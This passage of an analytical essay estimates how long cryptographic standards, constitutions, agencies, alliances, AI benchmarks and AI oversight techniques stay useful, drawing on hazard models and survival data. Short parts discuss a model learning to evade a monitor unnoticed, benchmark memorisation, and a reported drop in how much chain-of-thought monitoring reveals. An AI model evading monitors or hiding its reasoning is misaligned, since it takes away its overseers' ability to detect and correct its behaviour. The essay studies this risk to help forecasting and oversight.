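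The attack did not end the useful life of either standard, but it does matter for a forecast. CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements in the near future, but does not know whether they will make the standards easier to break. A hazard model based on age would not account for this. A better one would include how much computation the best known attack needs, much as the threshold model uses a benchmark's current score. Such attacks can give years of warning. SHA-0 lasted six years after the first theoretical attack, and SHA-1 lasted twelve. HAWK had no users, but if it had, they would have had no public warning.

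NIST also treats lifespan as something to revise when the threat changes. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it was still confident in its post-quantum standards but told organisations to speed up their move away from older encryption. Its earlier plan, which NAESB reproduces, would have stopped allowing RSA signatures after 2035. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST will soon publish a faster timetable. RSA is 49 years old, so the Lindy estimate would give it an even chance of lasting until 2075.

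Some endings may also be missing from the public record. On December 2, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*), but did not name the affected systems. Anyone compiling lifespans today would have to record those systems as still secure, even though a few people may know otherwise.

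### Wear, replacement and attack

Whether this evidence helps with AI depends on why a benchmark, safety technique or rule stops being useful. Some technologies fail because the world around them changes, even if nobody finds a new weakness. The encryption standard DES, published in 1977, had a 56-bit key, and by 1998 computing was cheap enough for a purpose-built machine to find a key by trial and error in less than three days. A benchmark with sound tasks and secret answers is similar, so the threshold model should predict its lifespan better than the lifespans of other benchmarks would.

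Google's products and Wikipedia's facts usually ended because somebody chose to replace or remove them. Companies make the same kind of choice when they drop a benchmark from their launch reports or rewrite a safety policy. The hazard then depends mainly on the owner's priorities. One decision can end many things at once, as with Google's closures in 2011 and 2012, so ten promises by one company are much weaker evidence about lifespans than ten promises by ten companies.

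Secret software flaws resemble private test questions, which lose their value once they leak. Cryptographic schemes are the closest match for oversight techniques that a model might learn to evade, but the match is imperfect. Cryptographers gain prestige by publishing attacks, so users usually hear when a scheme is broken. Developers would get no such notice from a model that had learned to evade a monitor, so the monitor's recorded lifespan could be much longer than its useful life.

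Cryptographers don't rely on lifespan forecasts alone. CIRG recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics and building systems in which any one scheme can be replaced quickly. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) also treats quick replacement as a design goal. AI developers could likewise use several oversight techniques with different weaknesses, though this would protect them less if a single advance in capability could defeat every technique.

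## How long institutions, treaties and companies have lasted

Constitutions, public agencies, treaties and companies are a better comparison for AI rules and promises than hash functions are, because they also end mostly when somebody with the power to end them decides to. Researchers have compiled lifespans for hundreds or thousands of them. None of the studies below covers voluntary promises by companies, which would be the best match for AI safety commitments, so applying the results to AI requires some guesswork.

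### Constitutions

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) counted 792 constitutions in independent states between 1789 and 2006. Later constitutions had replaced 518 of them, governments had formally suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. The study treated a constitution as ended only if it was replaced or suspended, so changes made through its own amendment procedure did not count, however large.

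About 7% of constitutions lasted less than two years, half had ended by age 18, and only 19% reached 50. Interpolating between these points gives a median remaining life of 18 to 19 years at age 3 and about 23 years at age 18. The Lindy estimate would be 3 years at age 3 and 18 years at age 18. Constitutions therefore show a weak Lindy effect, since 15 more years of age add only four or five years to the median remaining life.

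The exact shape of the hazard is less certain, so the survival percentages are a safer basis for a forecast. In 2007 Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found two peaks, near ages 10 and 35, and thought that constitutions hardly began to settle before 50. Their 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, has a single peak at age 15. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) quotes the book's rates as 27 deaths per 1,000 constitutions a year at the peak and 20 per 1,000 by age 50. Those rates seem too low, because even a constant 27 deaths per 1,000 would give a median lifespan of about 26 years, and the publisher's summary of the book puts the median at 19. Perhaps the plotted curve holds some other risks constant.

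### Agencies, international organisations and companies

In 1967 the economist Anthony Downs claimed that the older a government bureau is, the less likely it is to die. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, tested this on 398 US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 227 of them (57%) had ended. The paper counted an agency as ended if the official government manual listed it as terminated and its name, functions, staff and organisation had all changed.

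The hazard started low, peaked at about year five and then fell unevenly, so Downs was wrong about the first few years. The date of the peak is uncertain. The hazards in years two and five were statistically indistinguishable, two of the fitted curves peaked between years five and twelve, and the paper's conclusion gives year twelve.

Carpenter and Lewis attribute the hump to how politicians learn about agencies. Politicians create an agency without knowing whether it will be competent or follow their wishes. They find out mainly from failures, which are rare, and closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse. So they wait, close the agencies whose failures pile up, and leave the rest alone. But Carpenter and Lewis admit that the same curve would appear if the coalition that created an agency protected it at first and then broke up, after which the agency slowly found new supporters.

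The reported median survival time of 12 years is probably too low. The data cover about 6,300 agency-years, in which 227 agencies ended, so the average hazard was 0.036 a year. If the hazard were constant, the median would be 19 years. The 12 years may be the median age in the records, with agencies still alive in 1997 treated as if they had ended then. Because the hazard was higher in the early years, the true median probably lies between 12 and 19 years.

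Lewis (2002) had reported in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that 62% of agencies created since 1946 had ended. The later analysis corrected some records and left out agencies that Congress or the president had set up to be temporary. Those end on schedule, so including them overstates how often ordinary agencies end.

International organisations seem to last longer. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, traced 561 organisations founded by governments between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 (39%) had ended by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, a figure that leaves out the 343 survivors. Deaths were most common in an organisation's first thirty years and became rarer after that. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815, a much lower rate than among minor ones.

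A company's age seems to make little difference to its chance of disappearing. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp et al., 2015) covers more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies and reports a roughly constant hazard, with half of companies disappearing within about ten years in every business sector.

| Population | Cases | What counts as the end | Lifespan | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
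| National constitutions | 792 | Replacement or suspension | Median 18–19 years | Rises early, then falls slowly |
| US federal agencies | 398 | Termination with a change of name, functions and staff | Median 12–19 years | Rises for a few years, then falls |
| International organisations | 561 | Dissolution, expiry, merger, replacement or ten years' inactivity | 39% ended by 2015 | Falls after about 30 years |
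| Listed companies | over 25,000 | Disappearance as a listed company | Median about 10 years | Roughly constant |

Studies of states disagree about whether the hazard rises with age. *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) found a constant hazard among a few dozen ancient empires. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2023) found that, among hundreds of premodern states, the risk of ending rose for about two centuries and then levelled off. The second study is more convincing because its sample is larger, but the two cover different kinds of state, which could explain part of the disagreement.

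### What predicts an ending besides age

Politics and legal form affected the survival of US agencies at least as much as age did. Carpenter and Lewis estimate that an agency created by statute had about a third of the hazard of one created by executive order, which a president can revoke alone. If one party controlled both Congress and the presidency when an agency began and the other party later controlled both, the hazard was about 3.5 times as high as under the agency's creators. For comparison, the odds of ending were about twice as high in an agency's fifth year as in its first.

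Large budget deficits made agency closures less likely, although politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money. Carpenter and Lewis think this is because closing an agency costs money in the short run, for severance pay and the transfer of its duties.

The strongest result for constitutions is that flexible ones tend to last longer. Elkins and colleagues estimated how easy each constitution was to amend from its rules, such as the size of the majority required. Their model predicted a 70% chance of reaching age 50 for an easily amended constitution (one standard deviation above average) and 13% for a rigid one (one standard deviation below). The real difference may be smaller, because the 70% is hard to reconcile with the 19% of all constitutions that reached 50. Constitutions that let courts review laws had 0.57 times the hazard of the others, probably because judges can adapt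 an old text to new conditions.

Being easy to amend may help a constitution last without preserving its content. Across 92 features, constitutions amended during a year correlated at 0.98 with their earlier versions, while new constitutions correlated at only 0.53 with the ones they replaced. Most amendments therefore change little. But South Korea has thoroughly rewritten its constitution by amendment several times, and a ruler who wants to stay in office may amend away a term limit instead of abolishing the constitution. Elkins and colleagues count the constitution as surviving in both cases.

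In one study of how long constitutions last, the model fit best when it included both shocks, such as coups and lost wars, and features of the constitution and the country. On the AIC, where lower is better, a model with only shocks scored 243, one with only features scored 194, and one with both scored 66. A forecaster can't use all of that improvement, because nobody knows the date of the next coup on the day a constitution takes effect, even though its amendment rules are already available.

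An organisation's age can offer little protection against a shock such as the First World War. Of the 47 international organisations that existed in 1914, 16 died during the war or in the decade after it. In 1914, those 16 were 22 years old on average, and the survivors were 23. Geography made a much bigger difference. Of the 12 European regional organisations, 9 died, compared with 4 of the 25 with global membership. The survivors also had more members, with an average of 14 against 7 for those that died.

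Organisations with many members also had a lower hazard over the whole two centuries, but Eilstrup-Sangiovanni warns that successful organisations attract members and failing ones lose them. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organisation's risk of death rises with the share of its members that withdraw.

Military alliances are a closer match for safety promises, because they too are promises that may become burdensome to keep. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) records how 304 two-country alliances signed between 1816 and 1989 ended. In 34% of cases a member violated the agreement, in 25% the members renegotiated it, in 16% it had served its purpose, and in 11% an outside power conquered a member. Violations made up about 40% of the endings listed, so a forecaster who treated every ending as a broken promise would overstate the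 risk of violation by a factor of about 2.5.

Leeds and Savun kept these outcomes apart with a competing-risks model, which gives each way of ending its own hazard. The total hazard is the sum:

h(t) = h₁(t) + h₂(t) + h₃(t) + …

They also measured change since the alliance began, where earlier researchers had looked only at recent change. They reasoned that leaders sign an alliance because its benefits outweigh its drawbacks at the time, so it is in danger once conditions have changed enough since then. In *Terminating Alliances*, the published version, they report that violations became more likely after a member's power or political institutions changed, or after it found a new ally. Violations were less likely among democracies and when the alliance was tied to cooperation on other issues, because in both cases a member loses more by breaking its promise. If this is right, an old agreement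 is at risk only to the extent that conditions have changed since it was signed.

### Organisations that survive in name only

The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade organisation, stopped holding summits in 1994 and did not meet in full again until 2012. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, calls such organisations zombies. Gray studied 70 international economic organisations and classed each as alive if it met at least once a year and its members traded as much with each other as their size, distance and shared history would predict. A zombie still showed some activity, but its members traded less than predicted. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

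Counting zombies as dead would raise the share of failures from 10% to 48%. The trade test is debatable, since members may trade little for reasons outside the secretariat's control, and an organisation may have found other useful work. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, achieved little on trade but became an effective peacekeeper. Still, a measure of useful life needs some test of output, which a list of organisations that still have an office does not provide.

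Counting zombies as alive can also change the shape of the estimated hazard. Suppose organisations stop doing useful work at a constant rate of 0.05 a year, and members formally close only the inactive ones, also at 0.05 a year. The median useful life is 13.9 years, but the median time to formal closure is 33.6 years. The hazard of formal closure starts at zero and rises to 0.017 a year at age ten and 0.030 at age thirty. Organisations would seem to wear out with age in the official records, although their risk of becoming inactive stayed constant.

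Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts an organisation as dead after ten years without activity. This rule catches many zombie organisations but misses those that hold meetings and achieve nothing. The Arab Maghreb Union would also have counted as dead before it revived. Ordinary survival curves can't represent a revival, because they can only fall. In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray suggests comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record, which makes it easier to tell a temporary lull from a lasting decline.

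A broad definition of death causes the opposite problem. Successors replaced 61 of Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 218 dead organisations, and another 40 merged with or joined other bodies. The United Nations took over several functions of the League of Nations, for example. If these cases count as survival, the death rate falls from 39% to about 20%. The predictors change as well. European regional organisations had about seven times the hazard of global ones under the broad definition, but 2.3 times under the narrow one, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Carpenter and Lewis point to the same pattern in the US government, which often closes agencies but rarely gives up their tasks.

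### Choosing a reference class

A forecaster can place the same case in many classes, and each may lead to a different forecast. This is called the reference-class problem, and it arises even within one data set. Constitutions lasted an average of 32 years in Western Europe and 10.2 in Africa, and 21 years up to the First World War but only 12 since. A narrower class may resemble the new case more closely, but it contains fewer cases, and no formula determines how narrow the class should be.

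Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was nearly three years old when version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. Suppose the question is how much longer the document will stay in force, whatever changes the company makes to it. These are the forecasts for a three-year-old, with a constant hazard assumed in the second and third rows:

| Basis for the forecast | Median remaining life | Chance of ending within three years |
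|---|---|---|
| All constitutions | 18–19 years | 11% |
| Easily amended constitutions | 97 years | 2% |
| Listed companies | 10 years | 19% |
| Lindy estimate | 3 years | 50% |

Among constitutions, the easily amended ones seem the best match, because Anthropic can revise its policy without anyone else's consent. But their median life of 97 years is far too long for a document that depends on one company, since half of listed companies disappear in about ten years. The policy could end as a constitution does or because the company disappears, so it makes more sense to add the two hazards than to choose between them. That gives 0.007 + 0.069 = 0.076 a year, or a median of about nine years. Using the hazard for all constitutions instead gives a median of about six and a half years. Both figures assume that the policy would not survive a takeover of the company, though it might.

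These figures apply only to the document as a whole, so a forecast based on constitutions would have counted the removal of the pause promise as a successful amendment. Alliances are a better reference class for a single promise. But a state that breaks an alliance risks losing a partner it may need in a war, while an AI company that drops a safety promise may have much less to lose.

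## How long AI benchmarks last before saturation

Benchmarks leave a better record than alliances or safety promises because developers publish scores with most new models. Outsiders can use these scores to see roughly when the best models saturated a benchmark, but researchers use different events to mark the end of a benchmark's useful life.

### Human level, the ceiling and tied models

One way to date a benchmark's saturation is to find when models match human performance on it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) charts each year's best score on many benchmarks as a percentage of the human baseline. By this measure, models now match or beat people on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In 2025 they also reached or came close to the human level on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Because these percentages are relative to the human baseline, they can differ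 from raw scores. Stanford HAI describes performance on SWE-bench Verified as rising to "close to 100%" in 2025, but the raw scores it lists for late 2025 are 76% to 77%.

A benchmark can still be useful for comparing models after they match human performance. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives the example of tests in which AI systems have to speed up a program or improve another model's training. Such tests can still rank models long after the best ones overtake people.

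A near-perfect score is a more natural end point, but the highest achievable score is often below 100%. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* that errors in the answer key can make a perfect score impossible. Stanford HAI reports that 2% to 42% of questions are invalid, depending on the benchmark, with the highest rate on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. However, the axis of its chart is labelled "Precision@50", which suggests that the 42% applies only to the 50 most suspicious questions. That would be 21 invalid questions, far fewer than 42% of the test.

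Akhtar and colleagues consider a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close together to tell apart and near the highest score that seems achievable. If the models are tied well below that ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated. This difference matters for forecasting useful life because a stagnated benchmark may become useful again when a new kind of model pulls ahead.

### The saturation index

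To measure how closely the top models are tied, Akhtar and colleagues compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. They first estimate how much each score could vary by chance. For a score s on a test with n questions, the standard error is

SE(s) = √(s(1 − s)/√n).

They then divide the gap between the two scores by its own standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)

The saturation index, exp(−R²), equals 1 when the five models tie exactly and approaches 0 as the gap grows. In the study, an index of at least 0.7 counts as high and one of at least 0.9 as very high.

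On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth best 98.2%. Taking the square root of 500, about 22.4, as the effective sample size gives standard errors of 0.019 and 0.028 for the two scores and 0.034 for the gap between them. R, the gap divided by its standard error, is therefore 0.010/0.034, or 0.30. The index, exp(−R²), is exp(−0.087), or 0.92.

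This formula divides by √n instead of the usual n, so it treats 500 questions as if they were 22. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n because their tests range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise almost never have counted as saturated. With the usual n, the index for MATH-500 falls from 0.92 to 0.14, which the study would class as low. When the researchers made this change across all their benchmarks, only 18.3% stayed in the same category, although the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many have saturated.

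The formula also gives an odd result for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. The top five models were 11.4 percentage points apart, which gives an R of 1.23. That is below 1.96, the study's cut-off for telling models apart at the 95% level, yet the study says the benchmark still separates them strongly. The description seems right and the formula too cautious, because with the usual standard error the gap is almost nine times what chance alone would typically produce.

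Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as the ceiling in their formula, so it doesn't measure how far models are from the benchmark's actual ceiling. A benchmark can count as saturated whenever its top scores are tightly clustered, even if they are low. LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation. Their count of saturated benchmarks therefore includes some that may recover.

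How long GPQA Diamond lasted depends on how saturation is defined. It came out in November 2023, and models reached or approached the human level during 2025. By about the end of that year, the top five scores ran from 82.9% to 87.7%, which gives an index of 0.80 with the study's figures. The best model still missed about one question in eight. On May 5, 2026, when the benchmark was 30 months old, Epoch AI called it "clearly saturated" and said it had shown "remarkable staying power".

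### What sixty benchmarks show

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had reasonably current leaderboards, then added others to fill gaps. Of the final 60, 29 had a high or very high saturation index, and for 14 of those it was very high.

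Older benchmarks were slightly more likely to be saturated: 54.5% of those more than 60 months old were, compared with 42.9% of those less than 24 months old. This difference of 11.6 percentage points is not statistically significant, because its standard error must be at least 13 points however the 60 benchmarks were divided among the age groups.

The researchers then fitted a regression using age, test size, popularity and several design features. Age and test size were the most consistent predictors, and the regression explained 88% of the variation in the index. That figure measures the fit to these 60 benchmarks and doesn't show how well the regression would predict new ones. The effect of test size is also partly built into the index. If MATH-500 had 2,000 questions and the same scores, its index would fall from 0.92 to 0.84. Larger tests do separate AI models better, but the regression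 adds little evidence for this.

Most other features that designers hope will extend a benchmark's life made little difference. Benchmarks with multiple-choice answers saturated about as often as those with free-form answers. Multilingual benchmarks were saturated less often than English-only ones, but they were also younger, averaging 33 months old compared with 49. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to hold up better than others of similar age.

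The claim that hiding test questions does not delay saturation rests on only four private benchmarks, compared with 56 public ones. If two of the four had saturated, the true saturation rate for private benchmarks could lie anywhere from 7% to 93%. OpenAI found that models from three companies had memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified, so keeping questions secret probably protects a benchmark from memorisation, but it can't stop models from becoming good enough to answer the questions without having seen them.

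### Why old benchmarks are not more saturated

A constant hazard does not easily explain the small difference in saturation between young and old benchmarks. Of the benchmarks under 24 months old, 57.1% were unsaturated. If their average age was 18 months, a constant hazard would leave 57.1% of the remainder unsaturated after each further 18 months, or about 11% (0.571⁴) at 72 months. The actual share among benchmarks over 60 months old was 45.5%.

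The assumed ages don't explain the gap. If every young benchmark were exactly 24 months old and every old one exactly 60, the expected share would still be only 25%. Chance could explain more of it. For example, the 54.5% could represent 12 of 22 benchmarks. With a sample that small, the true unsaturated share might be as low as a quarter, but it is very unlikely to be as low as 11%.

The alternative, a falling hazard, would fit the shares observed at 18 and 72 months only if the hazard fell extremely fast. A Weibull curve through both points has a shape parameter of 0.25, which would give a benchmark still unsaturated at six years a median remaining life of more than 70 years. That is far too long for a fixed set of questions while AI keeps improving.

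Differences in difficulty could produce the same pattern even if no benchmark becomes more durable. The two shares fit a population in which 45.5% of benchmarks never saturate and the rest have a constant hazard with a median life of eight months. Benchmarks certainly differ in difficulty at launch. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a benchmark as already dead if the top model scores 80% on release day, and recommends a starting score between 0.1% and 10%. It cites Ofir Press, the creator of SWE-bench, who suggests writing questions so hard that models would still score zero after improving threefold.

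But a low starting score only delays saturation. GPT-2 scored 6.9% on the MATH problems in 2021, and by about the end of 2025 five models had passed 98%. A forecaster could therefore read the 45.5% only as "not yet", and would need to know how far each benchmark's threshold was from current models' scores.

Another explanation is that AI progress has sped up, so AI has improved more over the lifetime of young benchmarks than it did when old ones were the same age. This can explain only part of the difference, because the old benchmarks have also existed through the recent years of fast progress. If METR's time horizons doubled every seven months before 2023 and every four months after, an 18-month-old benchmark at the end of 2025 had existed for about 4.5 doublings and a 72-month-old one for about 14. If the hazard per doubling were constant, about 17% of the old benchmarks would be unsaturated,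 up from 11%. Even if AI had made no progress before 2023, the figure would be only about 33%.

How the researchers chose their benchmarks may matter more. A benchmark that saturated in 2020 and then disappeared from developers' reports could not get into the sample. If 11% of old benchmarks were really unsaturated and the study included all of them, it would have had to miss about 86% of the saturated ones to produce the observed share. That is a large fraction, but developers have little reason to keep reporting a test that every model passes. Old leaderboards cause a similar error. Akhtar and colleagues warn that many are not updated regularly and may leave out new models. If developers stopped submitting scores while the top models were still far apart, the benchmark would keep looking unsaturated.

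Recovery from stagnation could also keep up the share of unsaturated benchmarks. Suppose that the top models on a benchmark become tied at a rate of 0.05 a month and separate again at 0.04 a month. Then 55% of benchmarks would be unsaturated at 18 months and 45% at 72 months, very close to what the study found. These rates are invented, and benchmarks with scores near 100% can't recover in this way. But in slides on the study, Akhtar and colleagues give an example of recovery: the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, stagnated until a new type of model arrived.

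The study observed each benchmark only once, so it can't show which explanation is right. Missing benchmarks and recoveries seem more plausible than a hazard that almost vanishes with age. If they are the explanation, the percentages do not trace a survival curve, and the many unsaturated old benchmarks are poor evidence for a Lindy effect. Following a fixed list of benchmarks from launch would be a much better test. The researchers recommend collecting leaderboard data continuously.

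### Neglected benchmarks and sudden bursts

Benchmarks can also stop being useful because few researchers use them. In a larger study of earlier benchmarks, Ott and colleagues used Papers With Code, a public collection of AI results, to follow 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing up to about 2021. Only 51% had results from three or more dates. Among language datasets that first appeared in 2018, the most popular 22% were used in as many papers as all the others combined.

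The data don't show that people abandoned the other 49% of benchmarks before models solved them. Ott and colleagues estimated that the collection contained only about a third of the record-setting results in published papers, so some benchmarks that look neglected may have been in regular use. They counted a benchmark as disbanded if it had no results from a given year onwards. Very few were disbanded before 2020, and the peak in 2021 may partly reflect when the data ended.

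A hazard model of benchmark lifetimes should include neglect as well as saturation. A benchmark, like an alliance, can end in several ways, each with its own hazard rate. Developers may lose interest in a test that still separates models well, so a forecast based only on saturation would overestimate how long people will keep reporting scores.

Ott and colleagues also sorted 1,079 score histories from 654 benchmarks by their shape:

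| Shape of the score history | Histories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

Each benchmark's history had to include at least five results over at least a year, so the sample excludes benchmarks that models solved within months. Even so, in more than a fifth of the histories, results stayed flat for a long period and then improved quickly. A forecaster who saw only the flat period might have predicted that the benchmark would last a long time.

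Scores still sometimes rise in bursts. Epoch AI reports that Claude Mythos scored 80% on a test of keeping track of very long inputs, on which earlier models had scored less than 40%. Some bursts may come from the percentage scale. If a test's questions are all similarly hard, steady progress will barely move the score at first, then raise it quickly as models reach the level that most questions require.

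### The three versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI puzzles show both a burst and how hard it is to date the end of a benchmark's usefulness. Researcher François Chollet designed them to test whether AI can solve unfamiliar problems, and a foundation called ARC Prize now runs them. It announced ARC-AGI-2 on March 24, 2025, and ARC-AGI-3 on March 25, 2026.

ARC-AGI-2 contains static puzzles that people can solve without training. Entrants in the annual ARC Prize contest must run their systems offline on limited hardware, and the target score is 85%. The winning score in 2025 was 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner in 2026 scored 91.25% and that four teams passed the target.

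The jump seems to have come from many improvements rather than a single invention. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with a compressed open-source model, running for twelve hours on four graphics chips. Independent agents wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another agent checked and revised their answers. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices. A forecaster watching for one breakthrough might have missed this kind of progress.

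ARC Prize had already decided to retire the benchmark from its contests, and its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page lists 2026 as the final year. The last contest would have been in 2026 even if nobody had passed the target, so a data set of contest lifespans should not treat that date as evidence of how quickly models improved.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games with no instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results from September 3, 2026, just over five months after the benchmark's launch. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. With a harness that also preserved its internal reasoning between moves, the model scored 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 was therefore saturated within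 six months if the second harness counts, but scores on the standard harness still had plenty of room to rise.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled with settings that retained its reasoning and condensed long histories. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings. The higher scores are the relevant ones for judging what the best AI systems can do. The standard harness may still be useful for comparing models under equal conditions.

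### Dates for individual benchmarks

The table below lists the cases whose dates are best known. "At most" means the event had happened by the time someone checked, and "at least" means it had not. The dates from the study of 60 benchmarks are approximate because the time of its check, around the end of 2025, is inferred from the ages in its sample.

| Benchmark | Launch | Latest dated evidence | Useful life on that evidence |
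|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Unsaturated around the end of 2025 (Akhtar and colleagues) | at least 6 years |
| MMLU | 2020 | Models at or above human level by the end of 2025 (Stanford HAI) | at most 6 years |
| MATH | March 2021 | Index of 0.92 on MATH-500 around the end of 2025 (Akhtar and colleagues) | at most 57 months |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | Saturated by May 2026 (Epoch AI) | at most 30 months |
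| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | OpenAI stopped reporting scores in February 2026 | 18 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Index of 0.22 around the end of 2025 (Akhtar and colleagues) | at least 11 months |
| METR's task suite | March 2025 | METR warned about its upper limit in May 2026 | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Four teams above 85% in December 2026 (Faisal) | at most 20 months |
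| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | March 2026 | Best score of 62.7% in September 2026 (ARC Prize) | at least 5 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, reasoning preserved | March 2026 | Best score of 99.9% in September 2026 (ARC Prize) | at most 5 months |

Benchmarks' useful lives seem to shrink from about five years to a few months. Some of this decline is probably real, since capability has been growing faster, and Stanford HAI concludes that tests meant to last for years now saturate in months. But the table exaggerates the trend. A benchmark from March 2025 could be listed as ended by December 2026 only if it lasted 20 months or less. Any benchmark from the same month that will last five years is still in use, so its lifespan can't yet raise the average.

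The rows also use different end points. MMLU's date is based on human-level performance, GPQA's on an expert's judgement and ARC-AGI-2's on a contest target. Larger models without the contest's hardware limits may have passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 earlier. The table shows that two years was a fairly long life for a recent benchmark, but its data are too few and too varied to fit a reliable hazard curve.

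Humanity's Last Exam is still open, but its low index from 2025 is weak evidence about late 2026, because Stanford HAI reports that the best score rose by 30 percentage points in a single year. FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems from 2024, is also still open, but it is missing from the table because the only evidence is an impression. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a speaker imagines critics pointing out that FrontierMath was already approaching saturation after one or two years, despite its designers' efforts to make it last.

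A benchmark's type may predict how long it will last better than its age does. Epoch AI thinks that benchmarks can no longer rely on text-only questions that are easy to grade and that human experts can answer in a few hours, and it recommends giving up at least one of these features. For example, when its staff photographed the parts of an IKEA product and asked models which step of the manual first used each part, the best models scored only about 40%. Epoch AI has also built a version of FrontierMath from problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Forecasts of how long new tests like these will last should probably not use GPQA or MATH for comparison.

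### Forecasting the scores

Forecasters can also try to predict the score itself. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) tested several ways of doing this on six older benchmarks, then used the best one to forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified and two other tests of AI agents. The simplest kind of method in the paper starts with an input x, such as a model's release date. It keeps only the models that scored at least as high as every model with a smaller x, and fits an S-shaped curve to them:

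score = 1/(1 + exp(−(ax + b)))

The curve can't exceed 100%, and it becomes a straight line if each score p is converted to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)).

An S-shaped curve through two scores on SWE-bench Verified would have predicted a score of 95% at least five months too late. Stanford HAI lists 63.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, which have logits of 0.57 and 1.22. A straight line through these logits, which is an S-shaped curve in percentages, reaches 92% on September 1, 2026 and 95% in February 2027. A straight line through the raw percentages gives an impossible 101% for September 1, 2026. The best score on Vals AI's list that day was 97.0%.

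Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, and the scores came from different testers. More importantly, even a correct forecast of the score would not have predicted when the benchmark stopped being useful. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified when the best score was 80.9%, after an audit found broken tasks and signs of memorisation.

Cotra's January forecast of METR time horizons also looked much too low within two months, and the calculation for SWE-bench Verified was wrong in the same direction. Such errors make benchmarks seem likely to last longer than they do, though these two cases don't prove that forecasters are generally too cautious.

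A forecast can be hard to score if the benchmark changes after the forecast is made. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the results of seven AI systems on two versions of METR's task suite. Each doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). A forecast of four doublings that was exactly right on the old version would therefore look too low on the new one, which would show about 4.8.

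Costa also compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Scores on MMLU-Pro seemed to be lower by a similar amount in logits for every system, but the drop in percentage points varied with the MMLU score. If the drop were one logit, for example, a score of 90% would become 77%, while 70% would become 46%. A forecaster who subtracted the same number of percentage points from every score would get the trend on the new test wrong. These conversions are rough because each comparison covers only six or seven systems, but they show why a forecast should name the benchmark version.

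A saturation forecast should name the test conditions. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning. A forecast that ARC-AGI-3 would saturate by September 2026 could be called right or wrong depending on which score the forecaster meant.

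## How long oversight techniques keep working

Oversight techniques leave much less of a record than benchmarks do. They tend to get worse gradually, their most serious failures may go unnoticed, and a technique that fails on one model can still work on another.

All of these problems appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September. OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how much a monitor could learn from Astra's chain of thought, compared with earlier models. Most of the gap came from Astra writing less, and it largely closed when the model reasoned at greater length. Monitoring still worked as well as before on GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. OpenAI could measure the decline only because it used tests in which it already knew what the model had done. In ordinary use, the monitor's record looks the same whether it missed something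 or there was nothing to find.

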